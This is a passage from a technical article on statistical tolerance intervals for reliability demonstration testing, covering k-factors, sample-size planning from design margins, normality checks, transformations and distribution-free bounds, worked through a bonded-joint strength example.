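| One limit, mean and standard deviation unknown | Form A, with factors in Annex C and the exact formula in Annex A |
| Two limits, mean and standard deviation unknown | Form B, with factors in Annex D |
| Either the mean or the standard deviation known | Exact formulas in Annex A |
| Several normal samples with a common standard deviation | Form C, with factors in Annex D |
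| Any continuous distribution | Form D, with sample sizes in Annex E |

ISO replaced the 2005 edition's long tables for a known standard deviation with formulas and added the procedure for several samples. The standard has no factor for equal-tailed intervals, and all its procedures require independent observations.

Most users will not need the tables. In the free statistical language R, one line gives the one-sided factor for the joints:

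`qt(0.95, df = 19, ncp = sqrt(20) * qnorm(0.95)) / sqrt(20)`

The first 0.95 is the confidence and the second is the reliability. Young's *tolerance* package for R calculates the limits from the data with `normtol.int`, where `alpha` is 1 − C and `P` is R. For two-sided intervals, `method = "EXACT"` selects the exact factor and `method = "OCT"` the equal-tailed one. The package also includes several older approximations from when noncentral distributions were hard to compute. The commercial packages Minitab and JMP use the noncentral t distribution for one-sided limits and solve an equation for the two-sided factor. Small differences between an old report and a new calculation may therefore come from the method rather than a mistake.

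### Common errors

**Swapping confidence and reliability.** ISO puts reliability first, while Young and Minitab put confidence first. For 20 units, the factor is 3.295 for 95% confidence and 99% reliability, but 2.808 for 99% confidence and 95% reliability. An engineer who needed the first factor but swapped the two values would set the limit for the joints too high, at 9.78 N instead of 9.05 N. With seven units or fewer, the same swap would make the limit too low. A 95/95 calculation cannot reveal the mistake because both values are the same, so a reviewer should test a spreadsheet using unequal values.

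**Using a one-sided factor for two limits.** With 20 units, the interval x̄ ± 2.396·s supports only about 91% reliability with 95% confidence, or 95% reliability with about 82% confidence. The factor 2.396 is the one-sided 95/95 value, which allows 5% of the population beyond a single limit, but this interval has two limits.

The k-factor assumes the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by n − 1. Spreadsheets also offer the population version, which divides by n and gives a smaller result. Using it for the joints would reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 N to 1.46 N and raise the limit by 0.09 N. With five units, it would reduce the standard deviation by 11%.

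Rounding k down can make a failing product appear to pass. The exact 95/95 limit for the joints is 10.406 N, so they would fail a requirement of 10.41 N, but rounding k from 2.396 to 2.39 would raise the limit to 10.415 N. It is safer to carry full precision through the calculation and round only the final limit, away from the mean. ISO rounds lower limits down and upper limits up in its worked examples for this reason.

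## Planning the sample size from the design margin

A 95/95 success run takes at least 59 units, however strong the product is. An engineer can run a tolerance-limit test with as few as two, but the k-factor rises as the sample shrinks, so the mean of a smaller sample has to clear the specification limit by more standard deviations. The sample mean would have to lie 26 sample standard deviations above 10 N with two joints, 4.2 with five joints, and 2.4 with 20.

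A large design margin therefore makes a small sample possible. A product with normally distributed measurements and a true margin of six standard deviations passes the five-unit test about 91% of the time. With a margin of three standard deviations, it passes only about 28% of the time, although 99.9% of its units are good.

### The chance of passing

Before testing, the engineer can calculate how likely a product is to pass. The derivation follows the one for k, with the true design margin M = (μ − L)/σ in place of z_R. The product passes if x̄ − k·s is at least L. Rearranging and dividing by σ/√n gives

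Z + √n·M ≥ k·√n·(s/σ),

and dividing by s/σ puts a noncentral t variable on the left, as before. The pass probability is therefore

P(pass) = P(T ≥ k·√n),

where T follows the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter √n·M. In R, this is `1 - pt(k * sqrt(n), df = n - 1, ncp = sqrt(n) * M)`. For a normal population, M is the normal quantile of the true reliability, so a plot of this probability against the true reliability is the test's *operating characteristic*.

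If M equals z_R, the product exactly meets the requirement and passes with probability 1 − C. King and Smith (1979) point out in *Tolerance Limits and Variables Sampling Plans* that, at 95% confidence, a product that exactly meets the requirement fails the test 95% of the time. A success-run test would fail this product just as often.

If the bonded joints' true margin equaled their observed margin of 2.667, a new sample of 20 would pass 95/95 only 75% of the time. Fourteen joints would be enough if the sample reproduced the same mean and standard deviation, but a test of 14 joints would pass only 58% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need 29 joints.

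### Counting and measuring at the same chance of passing

Comparing 59 counted units with 20 measured ones is misleading without also comparing how often a good product passes each test. The table compares the two tests at 95/95 for normally distributed products. The last column gives the smallest measured sample size at which a product passes at least as often as it does in the success run.

| True reliability | Design margin | 59 counted, no failures | 20 measured | Measured units that match the 59 |
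|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.88 | 17% | 14% | 28 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 30% | 25% | 27 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 55% | 47% | 25 |
| 99.5% | 2.58 | 74% | 69% | 23 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 20 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 18 |

A product that is 99.9% reliable is about as likely to pass a tolerance-interval test on 20 measured units as a pass/fail test on 59. If the product is less reliable, the 20-unit test is harder to pass, and it needs a few more units to give the same chance of passing as the pass/fail test.

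The saving is larger at 95/99. A success run needs 299 units and passes a 99.99%-reliable product 97.1% of the time. A tolerance interval gives the same chance of passing with 36 measured units. If the product is only 99.9% reliable, the success run passes 74% of the time, and a tolerance interval needs about 47 measured units to match that rate.

An approximation shows where these numbers come from. The tolerance limit x̄ − k·s varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about σ·√((1 + k²/2)/n), where the 1 comes from the mean and the k²/2 from the standard deviation. Fitting both risks into the gap between the product's margin and the required one gives

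n ≈ (1 + k²/2) · ((z_C + z_P) / (M − z_R))²,

where z_P is the normal quantile of the desired pass probability. The k in this formula lies between z_R and M:

k ≈ (z_R·z_P + M·z_C) / (z_C + z_P).

For the joints at 95/95 with a 90% chance of passing, k is about 2.22 and the estimated n is 28.4, close to the exact 29. Halving the gap M − z_R roughly quadruples the sample size. Pass/fail testing needs a sample size roughly proportional to 1/(1 − R), so tolerance intervals save more as the required reliability rises.

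NASA has made the same kind of comparison for spacecraft requirements, where each "unit" is one run of a computer simulation. In *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement Variables Acceptance Sampling Calculators*, Johnson and White (2012) wanted a plan that would pass a design with a 0.1% failure rate at least 80% of the time and one with a 0.5% failure rate at most 10% of the time. Counting failures required 777 runs, with one failure allowed. Measuring a normally distributed output required 88 runs, or 18 if the standard deviation was known. The 88 is about five times the 18 because the formula multiplies the sample size by 1 + k²/2 when the standard deviation is unknown, and k was 2.886.

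Johnson and White also checked each plan with 100,000 simulated tests. In the simulations, the 88-run plan passed the bad design 10.9% of the time, slightly above its 10% target. The exact k-factor for 88 runs is about 2.894, so the approximate factor made the test slightly too easy to pass.

### Thin margins

If a product barely exceeds the reliability requirement, even a measured test needs a large sample. At 95/95, a product that is 97% reliable fails each of the 59-unit pass/fail test and the 20-unit measured test more than four times in five. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the manufacturer would have to measure about 400 units, or run a pass/fail test on more than 800 and allow some failures. Few manufacturers would destroy 400 units when they could improve the product instead.

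King and Smith give an example with a large sample and a thin margin. The US Navy wants an oil–water separator whose discharge contains less than 15 parts per million of oil 85% of the time, with 95% confidence. The manufacturer analyses 170 samples and takes logarithms of the oil content because these are normally distributed. The upper tolerance limit is 15.6 parts per million, so the separator fails, though it would have passed if the Navy had set the limit at 20.

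The manufacturer could fairly object to this test, because a separator whose discharge was below 15 parts per million 90% of the time would pass only 76% of the time by King and Smith's figure (79% by an exact calculation). A test that only counted how many of the 170 samples exceeded 15 parts per million would be worse. It could allow 17 failures, and the same separator would pass about 56% of the time.

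The usual remedy is to widen the margin by raising the mean or reducing the spread. For the joints, a design change that cut the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.3 N would raise the margin from 2.67 to 3.08 and give a test of 20 joints close to a 95% chance of passing.

### From pilot data to a fixed plan

All these calculations need a value for the design margin, which the manufacturer doesn't know before testing. In *A Practical Guide to Statistical Verification*, a talk for systems engineers, Kolozs (2016) suggests estimating the mean and standard deviation from preliminary tests, analysis or experience with earlier products. The engineer then divides the distance from the mean to the limit by the standard deviation and looks up the smallest sample whose k-factor is below the result.

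In Kolozs's example, a button must need more than 10 N to press. Preliminary tests give a mean of 11 N and a standard deviation of 0.5 N, so the limit is two standard deviations below the mean. The smallest sample size in the 90/90 table with a k-factor below 2 is 15, which has a k-factor of 1.867. This procedure is easy to follow, but it leaves out the probability of passing the test. If the preliminary figures are exactly right, a sample of 15 buttons has only about a 65% chance of passing, and a 90% chance requires 31 buttons.

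Young describes a similar "back-of-the-envelope" method and warns that it is only for planning. The worked example shows why an engineer should check the software's answer. The milk producer wants at least 90% of containers to hold between 0.990 and 1.010 litres, and assumes a mean of 1.004 and a variance of 0.001. The program returns a sample size of five. But a variance of 0.001 is a standard deviation of 0.032 litres, so only about a quarter of containers would fall within the limits, and no sample size could be expected to demonstrate 90%.

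A better procedure allows for the error in the pilot data. Suppose the 20 bonded joints came from a prototype line, and the manufacturer must now demonstrate 95/95 on joints from the production line. The pilot standard deviation of 1.5 N could easily be too low. An 80% upper confidence bound for σ is

s·√((n − 1)/χ²) = 1.5 × √(19/13.716) = 1.77 N,

where χ² is the 20% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The choice of 80% is a judgment about how much risk of failing the test the manufacturer will accept, and has no effect on the 95/95 claim itself. With a pilot of only five joints, the same bound would multiply s by 1.56 instead of 1.18.

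The engineer next calculates the pass probability for several candidate sample sizes, using both the pilot figure and the cautious one. The mean stays at 14.0 N.

| Joints tested | Chance of passing if σ = 1.5 N | Chance of passing if σ = 1.77 N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 42% |
| 30 | 91% | 58% |
| 40 | 97% | 71% |
| 50 | 99% | 80% |
| 67 | 99.9% | 90% |

On the cautious assumption that σ is 1.77 N, the tolerance interval test needs 67 joints for a 90% chance of passing. A success run needs 59 joints but would pass only about half the time, because only about 98.8% of joints would hold 10 N. A counting plan that allows three failures in 153 joints would pass 89% of the time. If a larger pilot confirmed a σ of 1.5 N, the manufacturer could cut the main test from 67 joints to about 30, according to the table.

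The pilot mean is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.34 N, and production joints may differ from prototypes in ways that sampling-error formulas don't cover. An engineer concerned about either can recalculate the table with a lower mean.

The last step is to write down the final plan before the test. Kolozs recommends putting the acceptance criterion in the test procedure. For the production joints, the criterion could be: "Pull 67 randomly selected joints until they break. Accept if the sample mean minus 1.999 sample standard deviations is at least 10 N." The plan should also define what counts as an invalid test, such as a joint that slips in the grips, so that nobody decides this after seeing a low value.

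Fixing the sample size in advance matters because every extra attempt adds to the risk of passing a bad product. If a team tests 20 joints, fails, tests 20 more and recalculates with all 40, the risk rises from 5% to roughly 8%. The risk also rises if the team fails the measured test and then continues to 59 joints, hoping to claim a success run. A plan can allow a second stage, but the k-factors have to account for that stage from the start.

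Johnson and White recommend working out the pass/fail plan first and using it if the budget allows, because it requires the fewest assumptions. Otherwise, the engineer chooses a likely distribution, collects the sample that the corresponding plan requires, and checks the fit. If several distributions fit acceptably, Johnson and White advise using the plan with the lowest probability of acceptance.

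### The Faulkenberry–Weeks criterion

Some engineers plan a tolerance limit without a specification limit in view, for example to publish a strength value that designers will use later. They cannot calculate a pass probability, but they still want a limit that is not needlessly pessimistic. In 1968, the statisticians G. D. Faulkenberry and D. L. Weeks proposed a criterion for this case. The engineer chooses a proportion R′ larger than R and a small probability δ, and then finds the smallest sample for which

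P(the limit covers at least R′ of the population) ≤ δ.

The criterion adds to the usual guarantee a cap on how often the limit covers far too much. (In Young's account, the displayed inequality says "at least δ" where it should say "at most", although the explanation in words is correct.)

King and Smith show that, for a one-sided limit, the criterion is equivalent to a pass-probability calculation. Suppose a product has reliability exactly R′, so that a proportion R′ of its units lie above L. It fails the test when the tolerance limit falls below L, which is also when the limit covers more than R′ of the population. Capping the probability of covering more than R′ at δ is therefore the same as capping the chance of failing the product at δ.

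NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Normal Data*, the documentation for a sample-size program, gives a search procedure for the one-sided case. For each n, starting at 2, the program computes two factors:

- k₁ = t(n − 1; C; √n·z_R)/√n, the usual k-factor
- k₂ = t(n − 1; δ; √n·z_R′)/√n, the largest factor that still meets the cap

The search stops at the first n for which k₁ is no larger than k₂. For a 95/95 limit with R′ = 99% and δ = 10%, this requires 57 units, which gives a 99%-reliable product a 90% chance of passing. Pass/fail testing would require 153 units with three failures allowed, because the next smaller plan, 124 units with two failures allowed, passes such a product only 87% of the time.

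The required sample size depends strongly on R′. NCSS gives two-sided examples at 95% confidence and 90% reliability, with δ at 5%. Limiting the chance that the interval covers 95% or more of the population to 5% takes 179 units. Lowering R′ from 95% to 92.5% raises this to 866, and lowering it to 91% raises it to 5,910. Samples this large make sense only when an interval that is slightly too wide is expensive. Young's example for the milk producer uses R′ = 97% and δ = 10%, and needs 60 containers. Young also describes a way for engineers who have no basis for choosing R′ and δ to derive them from historical data, current data and the specification limits. With one set of historical figures, that method gives 42 containers.

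O'Reilly's *Sample Size Requirements for Tolerance Intervals, Tolerance Bounds, and Related Demonstration Tests*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Intervals*, gives one method for choosing the sample size for a limit of a given precision and another for a demonstration test with a desired probability of success. A manufacturer with a specification limit needs the second method.

With two specification limits, reliability no longer determines the probability of passing. A process with a centred mean and a wide spread can have the same reliability as one with an off-centre mean and a narrow spread, but a different chance of passing. Vasta (2021), in *Determining sample size for specification limits verification with tolerance intervals*, argues that most industrial tables cover tolerance limits but neglect the verification of limits that someone else has set. Vasta's method combines a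 two-sided tolerance interval with a joint test of the mean and variance. It finds the smallest sample that meets preset probabilities of passing a bad product and failing a good one. Vasta also examined how well the method performs when the data are not normal.

*Optimized sampling design and rationale for verification and validation* (Cheng, Kupfer and colleagues, 2019) covers sampling plans for proving a new design or process, which are less well known than plans for routine manufacturing and are needed especially often in the medical device industry. It provides formulas, sample-size tables and operating-characteristic curves for both counted and measured data, with examples of how to reach a high probability of passing. Engineers can use curves like these instead of computing noncentral t probabilities.

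### When measuring saves nothing

Fatigue testing is one exception, since Falk and Meeker's measured plans need 30 or 40 units, while pass/fail testing needs 29. The heart-valve component must survive 600 million cycles at 0.25% strain, where few units would fracture, so both measured plans also test at higher strains.

| Plan | Units at each strain level | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 each at 1.00%, 0.75%, 0.50% and 0.25% | 40 |
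| 2 | 5 each at 0.80% and 0.60%, 10 each at 0.40% and 0.25% | 30 |

The noncentral t formula does not apply to such a plan, so Falk and Meeker fit a model to earlier fatigue data, simulate test results from it and analyse them as if they were real. A simulated test passes if all ten units tested at 0.25% strain survive and the 95% lower bound on the strain that 90% of components survive for 600 million cycles exceeds 0.25%. Both plans passed all five simulated tests. The bounds ranged from 0.41% to 0.43% for the first plan and from 0.39% to 0.50% for the second, which is one reason they slightly prefer the larger plan.

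Five simulations are too few to support Falk and Meeker's estimate that the pass probability is greater than 80%. By the success-run formula, five passes out of five show with 95% confidence only that it is at least 55%. A few thousand simulations would show whether it exceeds 80% and would take little computing time.

If a pulling machine stops at 12 N and all 20 joints hold, the engineer knows only that each strength is above 12 N. The engineer can't compute a standard deviation from this, and the result counts only as 20 passes, short of the 59 needed for 95/95. To benefit from the smaller sample, the engineer has to pull the joints until they break. If only some break before the machine stops, the engineer needs methods for partly observed data, and the sample contains less information than 20 full measurements.

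At 99.9% reliability, 20 measured units replace 59 units tested pass/fail, so measuring is cheaper as long as the cost per unit, including the unit itself, is less than about three times as high. Measuring can easily exceed that limit. A precise measurement may need a laboratory, while a go/no-go gauge takes seconds. Pulling joints to failure destroys every one tested, whereas a brief pull to 10 N may leave a good joint fit for sale. ASQ's *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures* also describes measured plans as more complex to administer than pass/fail plans.

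Johnson and White found that measuring can require more runs than counting when the data are skewed, even if the engineer knows the shape of the distribution. For a requirement that took 777 counted runs, one plan for a Weibull distribution (often used for lifetimes) took 1,071 measured runs, a plan for a gamma distribution took 1,960, and another Weibull plan, with an upper limit, took 4,368. The first Weibull plan needs many runs because the means of the good and bad designs differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for normal data.

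At the other extreme, an exponential distribution with a lower limit needed only two runs. Johnson and White comment that two observations could never show that the distribution was exponential. Checking the distribution's shape may therefore take more units than the formula requires, and if the shape is wrong, the stated confidence no longer holds.

Some properties, such as whether a package is sterile or a latch catches, have only two outcomes. Recording the results as 1 and 0 and calculating their mean and standard deviation does not turn them into measurements. If all 20 latches in a sample catch, the standard deviation is zero and the "tolerance limit" is 1, however many latches in the population are faulty. Sometimes an engineer can find a continuous quantity behind the result, such as the force needed to open the latch. The tolerance limit then supports a claim about that force, but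 it supports a claim about the latch only if the force determines whether the latch works.

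## Checking normality and handling skewed or heavy tails

A sample of 20 bonded joints contains, on average, only one from the weakest 5% of the population, the group that matters for a 95/95 claim. A 95/99 claim concerns the weakest 1%, and about four in five samples of this size contain no joints from that group. With so few data in the tail, the tolerance limit relies on the assumption that strengths there follow a normal distribution. This assumption matters most when samples are small, which is also when tolerance limits are most attractive.

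### What a wrong shape does to the tail

The *exponential distribution*, which describes the waiting time between random events, is far from normal because it peaks at zero and has a long right tail. If its mean is 1, its standard deviation is also 1, and a proportion e^(−x) of the population lies above x. Suppose an engineer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly but wrongly assumes a normal curve.

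| Share meant to lie above the point | Normal-theory point | Share that really lies above it | Correct point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.64 | 7.1% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 3.33 | 3.6% | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 4.09 | 1.7% | 6.91 |

The failure rate is 1.4 times what the engineer expects for a 95% claim and 17 times for a 99.9% claim, so an approximation that is tolerable at 95% can be useless at 99.9%.

The direction of the skew also matters. No value in this population is below zero, but normal theory puts its 5% point at −0.64, so a lower limit would be needlessly pessimistic. A long tail is dangerous when it is on the same side as the limit. The joints have a lower limit, so the engineer should worry about a few joints that are much weaker than the rest.

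When the engineer estimates the mean and standard deviation from a sample, the k-factor's allowance for sampling error partly offsets the error from wrongly assuming normality. For 20 exponential measurements, an upper "95/95" limit calculated as if the data were normal has a true confidence of roughly 60%. This falls to about 40% with 100 measurements and below 1% with 1,000, because the k-factor shrinks towards 1.645 while the error from assuming a normal shape stays the same.

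Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, found the same pattern with a milder skew. Nuclear facilities often have only about ten measurements of a contaminated wall or object, so they tested methods on simulated samples of 10 and 30. The data were *log-normal*, meaning that their logarithms were normally distributed, with a standard deviation about 30% of the mean. The k-factor method understated the risk in 17% of samples of 10 and 25% of samples of 30, rather than the intended 5%. Treating the sample mean and standard deviation as exact understated it in about 70% of samples of either size.

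Canavos and Koutrouvelis simulated two-sided tolerance limits for heavy-tailed and skewed populations. The limits performed reasonably well at 90% coverage unless the tails were extremely heavy or the skew was large, but they were sensitive to non-normality at the higher coverages that most reliability claims require.

### Probability plots and normality tests

A *normal probability plot*, or Q-Q plot, is the simplest check. The engineer sorts the measurements and plots the i-th smallest against its expected position in a standard normal sample. This position is roughly the normal quantile for (i − 0.375)/(n + 0.25). For the smallest of the 20 joints it is −1.87, which corresponds to 11.2 N. Normal data fall near a straight line. With the measurements on the vertical axis, a right-skewed sample curves upwards, with both ends above the line. For a lower specification limit, a lower end that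 drops below the line is worrying because the weakest units are weaker than would be expected from a normal distribution.

In small samples, points on a normal probability plot stray from the line by chance even when the data are normal, and Retzer (2025), in *Normality Tests for small Sample Sizes*, warns that reading such plots is subjective. Comparing the plot with a dozen others generated from normal samples of the same size helps show whether it stands out.

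Formal tests replace this judgment with a number. The *Anderson–Darling test* measures the gap between the sample and the fitted normal curve, with extra weight on the tails. The engineer subtracts the sample mean from each sorted value, divides by the sample standard deviation, and finds the proportion P_i of a standard normal population below the result. The statistic is

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1) [ln P_i + ln(1 − P_(n+1−i))].

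*Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (2026) gives the usual small-sample correction, which multiplies A² by 1 + 0.75/n + 2.25/n². The test rejects normality at the 5% level if the result exceeds 0.787.

The *Shapiro–Wilk test* compares two estimates of the spread:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)².

The numerator comes from the sorted values x_(i), using weights a_i suited to a normal sample, and the denominator is the ordinary sum of squares. W is close to 1 for normal data and smaller otherwise. Software converts either statistic into a *p-value*, the probability that a normal population would produce a sample at least this far from normal. Analysts commonly compare the p-value with 0.05 to decide whether to assume normality, as in Minitab's *Interpret the key results for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)*.

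### Why passing a normality test is weak evidence

A normality test rejects normality only if the sample strongly contradicts it, which small samples rarely can. Razali and Yap (2011), in *Power comparisons of Shapiro-Wilk, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests*, drew 10,000 samples from each of 14 non-normal populations and measured each test's *power*, the proportion of samples for which it rejected normality. The Shapiro–Wilk test did best overall, followed by Anderson–Darling. The table gives the power of the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level for four of the populations. The second column gives the share of each population above the point that only 1% would exceed if the population were normal.

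| Population | Share above the normal "1%" point | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat, no tails) | 0% | 9% | 20% | 39% | 74% |
| Student's t, 7 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 1.4% | 9% | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| Gamma, shape 4 (moderate right skew) | 2.7% | 14% | 29% | 44% | 69% |
| Chi-squared, 4 degrees of freedom (strong right skew) | 3.2% | 24% | 53% | 75% | 95% |

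With 20 measurements, the moderately skewed population passes the test 71% of the time, although it would produce 2.7 times as many failures as a 99% claim allows. The Anderson–Darling test is slightly worse and rejects that population 25% of the time. With 50 measurements, the test rejects the harmless uniform population far more often than the heavy-tailed one.

Choosing another test helps only a little. *An Extensive Comparisons of 50 Tests for Normality* reports that the Shapiro–Wilk test has 14% power with 30 measurements and 20% with 50 against the logistic distribution, which looks like a normal curve with somewhat heavier tails. The best of the 50 tests reached 23% and 31%. The newer method in *A test for normality based on self-similarity* (2026) needed 100 measurements to reach 70% power against the uniform distribution, while Shapiro–Wilk needed 50. There is also no general rule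 about which departures are hard to detect. Huyut (2026), in *Normallik Testinde Örneklem Büyüklüğünün Yeterliliğine İlişkin Ampirik ve Asimptotik Perspektifler*, averaged results over groups of populations and found that skewed populations needed larger samples than symmetric ones, but the hardest population in the table above is symmetric.

People can easily read too much into a passed normality test. In the milk container example, Young runs the Shapiro–Wilk test on the 20 volumes, gets a p-value of 0.62 and concludes that this "confirms" normality. The result shows only that the sample is not clearly inconsistent with a normal distribution, and 20 values from many other distributions would also pass.

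With very large samples, by contrast, a normality test can reject data that are close to normal. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) tests the heights of 15,494 people, which look normal on a histogram, and gets an Anderson–Darling statistic of 4.6 against a critical value of 0.79. The departure is real but may be too small to matter. A Q-Q plot is more useful for samples this large because it shows where the data depart from normality.

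Minitab's *Data considerations for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* advises using the normal method only if you know that the population is normal, which is stricter than a p-value rule. That knowledge has to come mostly from outside the sample. Several hundred earlier measurements from the same process are much better evidence than a p-value from the 20 new ones, provided nothing relevant has changed. The normality test on the new sample can then help detect gross problems.

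### Rounded readings, screened units and outliers

A normally distributed product can fail a normality test because its readings were rounded. If the force gauge reads to the nearest newton, 20 joints will give perhaps six or seven distinct readings. The points on the probability plot then form steps, and a test designed for continuous data may reject normality because of the ties. Rounding to the nearest newton raises the standard deviation only from 1.50 to about 1.53 N, so the tolerance limit hardly changes. Coarser rounding is dangerous and calls for a finer instrument, because if every reading rounds to 14 N, the tolerance limit will also be 14 N.

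Earlier inspection can also remove the tail that the claim is about. Suppose the supplier pulls every joint to 12 N and discards those that break. The survivors have a mean of about 14.3 N and a standard deviation of about 1.3 N. A typical 95/95 limit from 20 joints rises from 10.4 N without screening to 11.2 N with it, although the bonding process is no better. The new limit is pessimistic for the screened joints, which all hold 12 N, and no longer carries 95% confidence for unscreened ones. The engineer needs to know which population the sample came from and which the claim covers.

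Outliers require investigation before any calculation. If a joint breaks at 8 N because it slipped in the grips, the test plan's definition of an invalid test applies. Otherwise the joint fails the requirement, and deleting its result would hide a failure the test is meant to detect. In one case that Blatman and colleagues analyse, 21 waste objects had a mean radioactivity of 31 becquerels per square centimetre, and the highest reading was 157. They kept that reading because they had no physical reason to reject it.

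An outlier on the safe side also distorts the limit. If 19 joints have a mean of 14.0 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N, adding one that holds 22 N raises the standard deviation to 2.3 N and lowers the 95/95 limit from 10.4 to 8.9 N. One unusually strong joint can make the product fail because the formula assumes a symmetric curve, where a joint that far above the mean implies that others are equally far below it.

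### A second failure mode

The most serious problem may leave no trace in the data. Suppose 95% of joints are normal, with a mean of 14.0 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N, but the other 5% have oil on the surface and break at about 5 N. A sample of n joints contains no oily joint with probability 0.95^n:

| Joints tested | Chance that none is oily |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
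| 59 | 5% |

The success run's guarantee still holds here. Slightly more than 5% of joints fail the requirement, so the chance that 59 in a row pass is below 5%, whatever causes the failures.

The normal-theory limit has no such protection. In 36% of samples, all 20 joints are good, and these samples pass 95/95 three times in four. Samples with an oily joint usually fail, because one value at 5 N lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The test therefore accepts this product about 27% of the time instead of at most 5%. If the good joints were stronger, the acceptance rate would approach 36%. A normality test cannot help, because the 20 joints in a sample without oily joints come from a normal distribution.

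This limits every remedy for small samples. If a method that uses 20 measurements passes a good product with probability p, it will still pass that product with probability at least about 0.36p when slightly more than 5% of the units acquire a separate defect, because a sample of 20 misses the defect about 36% of the time. To keep this probability below 5% for every possible defect, p would have to be below 14%, so the method would reject any good product more than 86% of the time. A useful 95/95 test on 20 units therefore has to rule out some populations by assumption. This constraint disappears only at 59 units.

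Engineering evidence can support that assumption. An engineer can examine the broken surfaces to see whether all 20 joints failed in the same way, although this cannot rule out a failure mode that did not appear in the sample. An engineer who knows the process may be able to show that oil cannot reach the surface, or a cheap visual check of a few hundred joints may bound the share that have oil on them.

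### Transformations chosen in advance

If the measurements are skewed, some function of them may be normal. Pollutant concentrations, for example, often vary by multiplication, with doubling about as common as halving, so their logarithms are roughly symmetric. The analyst takes logarithms, calculates the tolerance limit in the usual way and converts it back. The guarantee still holds because logarithms preserve order, so a limit that exceeds 95% of the logarithms converts to one that exceeds 95% of the original values. In Young's *tolerance* package, the option `log.norm = TRUE` does both conversions.

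The *Box–Cox transformation* covers a whole family of functions:

y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, or y = ln x if λ = 0.

A λ of 1 leaves the distribution's shape unchanged, 0.5 is equivalent to taking the square root, and −1 to taking the reciprocal. Software usually picks the λ that makes the sample look most normal, and a two-parameter version first subtracts a constant from x. Blatman and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for small samples, since a few values cannot determine λ well or show that the transformed tail is normal. The ordinary k-factor also does not account for the error in λ.

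Transformed data pass normality tests too easily, because the analyst has already adjusted them to look normal. Hawkins (2024), in *Testing Normality of Data Transformed by Maximum Likelihood Box Cox*, generated 10,000 log-normal samples of 100 values, fitted a Box–Cox transformation to each and applied the usual tests. A valid 5% test would have rejected about 5% of the samples, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected 1.65% after the one-parameter transformation, and the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected 0.25% after the two-parameter one. With Hawkins's correction formula, a Shapiro–Wilk p-value of 0.18 from 30 values after a one-parameter fit becomes a corrected p-value of 0.05.

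Trying transformations until the data pass a normality test has the same fault, and it lets the analyst choose the answer. The joints fail a 95/99 requirement of 10 N with a tolerance limit of 9.05 N. If the 20 strengths are spread as a normal sample typically is, the same calculation gives about 9.7 N on their logarithms and a little over 10.1 N on their reciprocals, and the reciprocal result passes. A normality test on 20 values with so little relative spread could seldom distinguish between these versions. The plan should therefore name the transformation before testing begins and justify it from physics or earlier data.

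### Other distributions and mixtures

Sometimes the way a product fails suggests a particular distribution. The strength of a part that breaks at the weakest of many small flaws tends to follow a *Weibull distribution*. Choosing this distribution instead of a normal one can change the result. With the joints' mean of 14.0 N and standard deviation of 1.5 N, the Weibull distribution has a longer left tail. Its 5% point is 11.3 N instead of 11.5 N, and its 1% point is 9.7 N instead of 10.5 N. About 1.3% of joints would fail at 10 N, compared with 0.4% under the normal distribution.

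Each distribution needs its own formula. For 20 measurements from an exponential distribution, the upper 95/95 limit is 4.52 times the sample mean, while the normal formula would typically give about 3.4 times the mean. When no formula exists, simulation can supply the factor, as in *Monte Carlo Estimation for Guaranteed Coverage Nonnormal Tolerance Intervals* (1995). The computer draws many samples from the assumed distribution and calculates, for each one, how many sample standard deviations the limit must be from the sample mean to cover the required share of the distribution. The factor is the value that is large enough in 95% of the samples. The stated confidence is correct only if the data follow the assumed distribution.

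A known second failure mode calls for a *mixture*, a population made up of two or more groups, each with its own distribution. *Tolerance limits under normal mixtures* (Mathew, Park and Zimmer, 2018) applies mixture tolerance limits to nuclear power plant safety, specifically to the peak temperature of the fuel cladding in an accident. A mixture of two normal groups has five unknowns: two means, two standard deviations and the share of each group. If the defective group is 5% of the population, a sample of 20 contains about one defective unit, which is too few to estimate that group's standard deviation. Mixture limits therefore suit large samples, or cases where the engineer already knows a good deal about both groups.

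### Bounds that hold for many shapes

In the online thread *Heuristic rationalization to not worry about normality assumption*, a practitioner asks for a reference to justify ignoring normality when the data are very far from the specification limit. Probability theory partly supports this intuition. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Cantelli's inequality* says that the share of the population lying t or more beyond the mean on one side is at most

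1 / (1 + t²/σ²).

At ten standard deviations the bound is 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Mild assumptions tighten it. If the distribution has a single peak, the Camp–Meidell inequality replaces t² with (9/4)t². If the curve is also convex in the tail (it flattens out as it falls), the Van Dantzig inequality replaces t² with (8/3)t². The table compares these bounds with the normal curve, treating the mean and standard deviation as known.

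| Assumption about the shape | Margin needed for 95% | Margin needed for 99% | Reliability at the joints' margin of 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.33 | 99.6% |
| Convex tail (Van Dantzig) | 2.67 | 6.09 | 95.0% |
| Single peak (Camp–Meidell) | 2.91 | 6.63 | 94.1% |
| None (Cantelli) | 4.36 | 9.95 | 87.7% |

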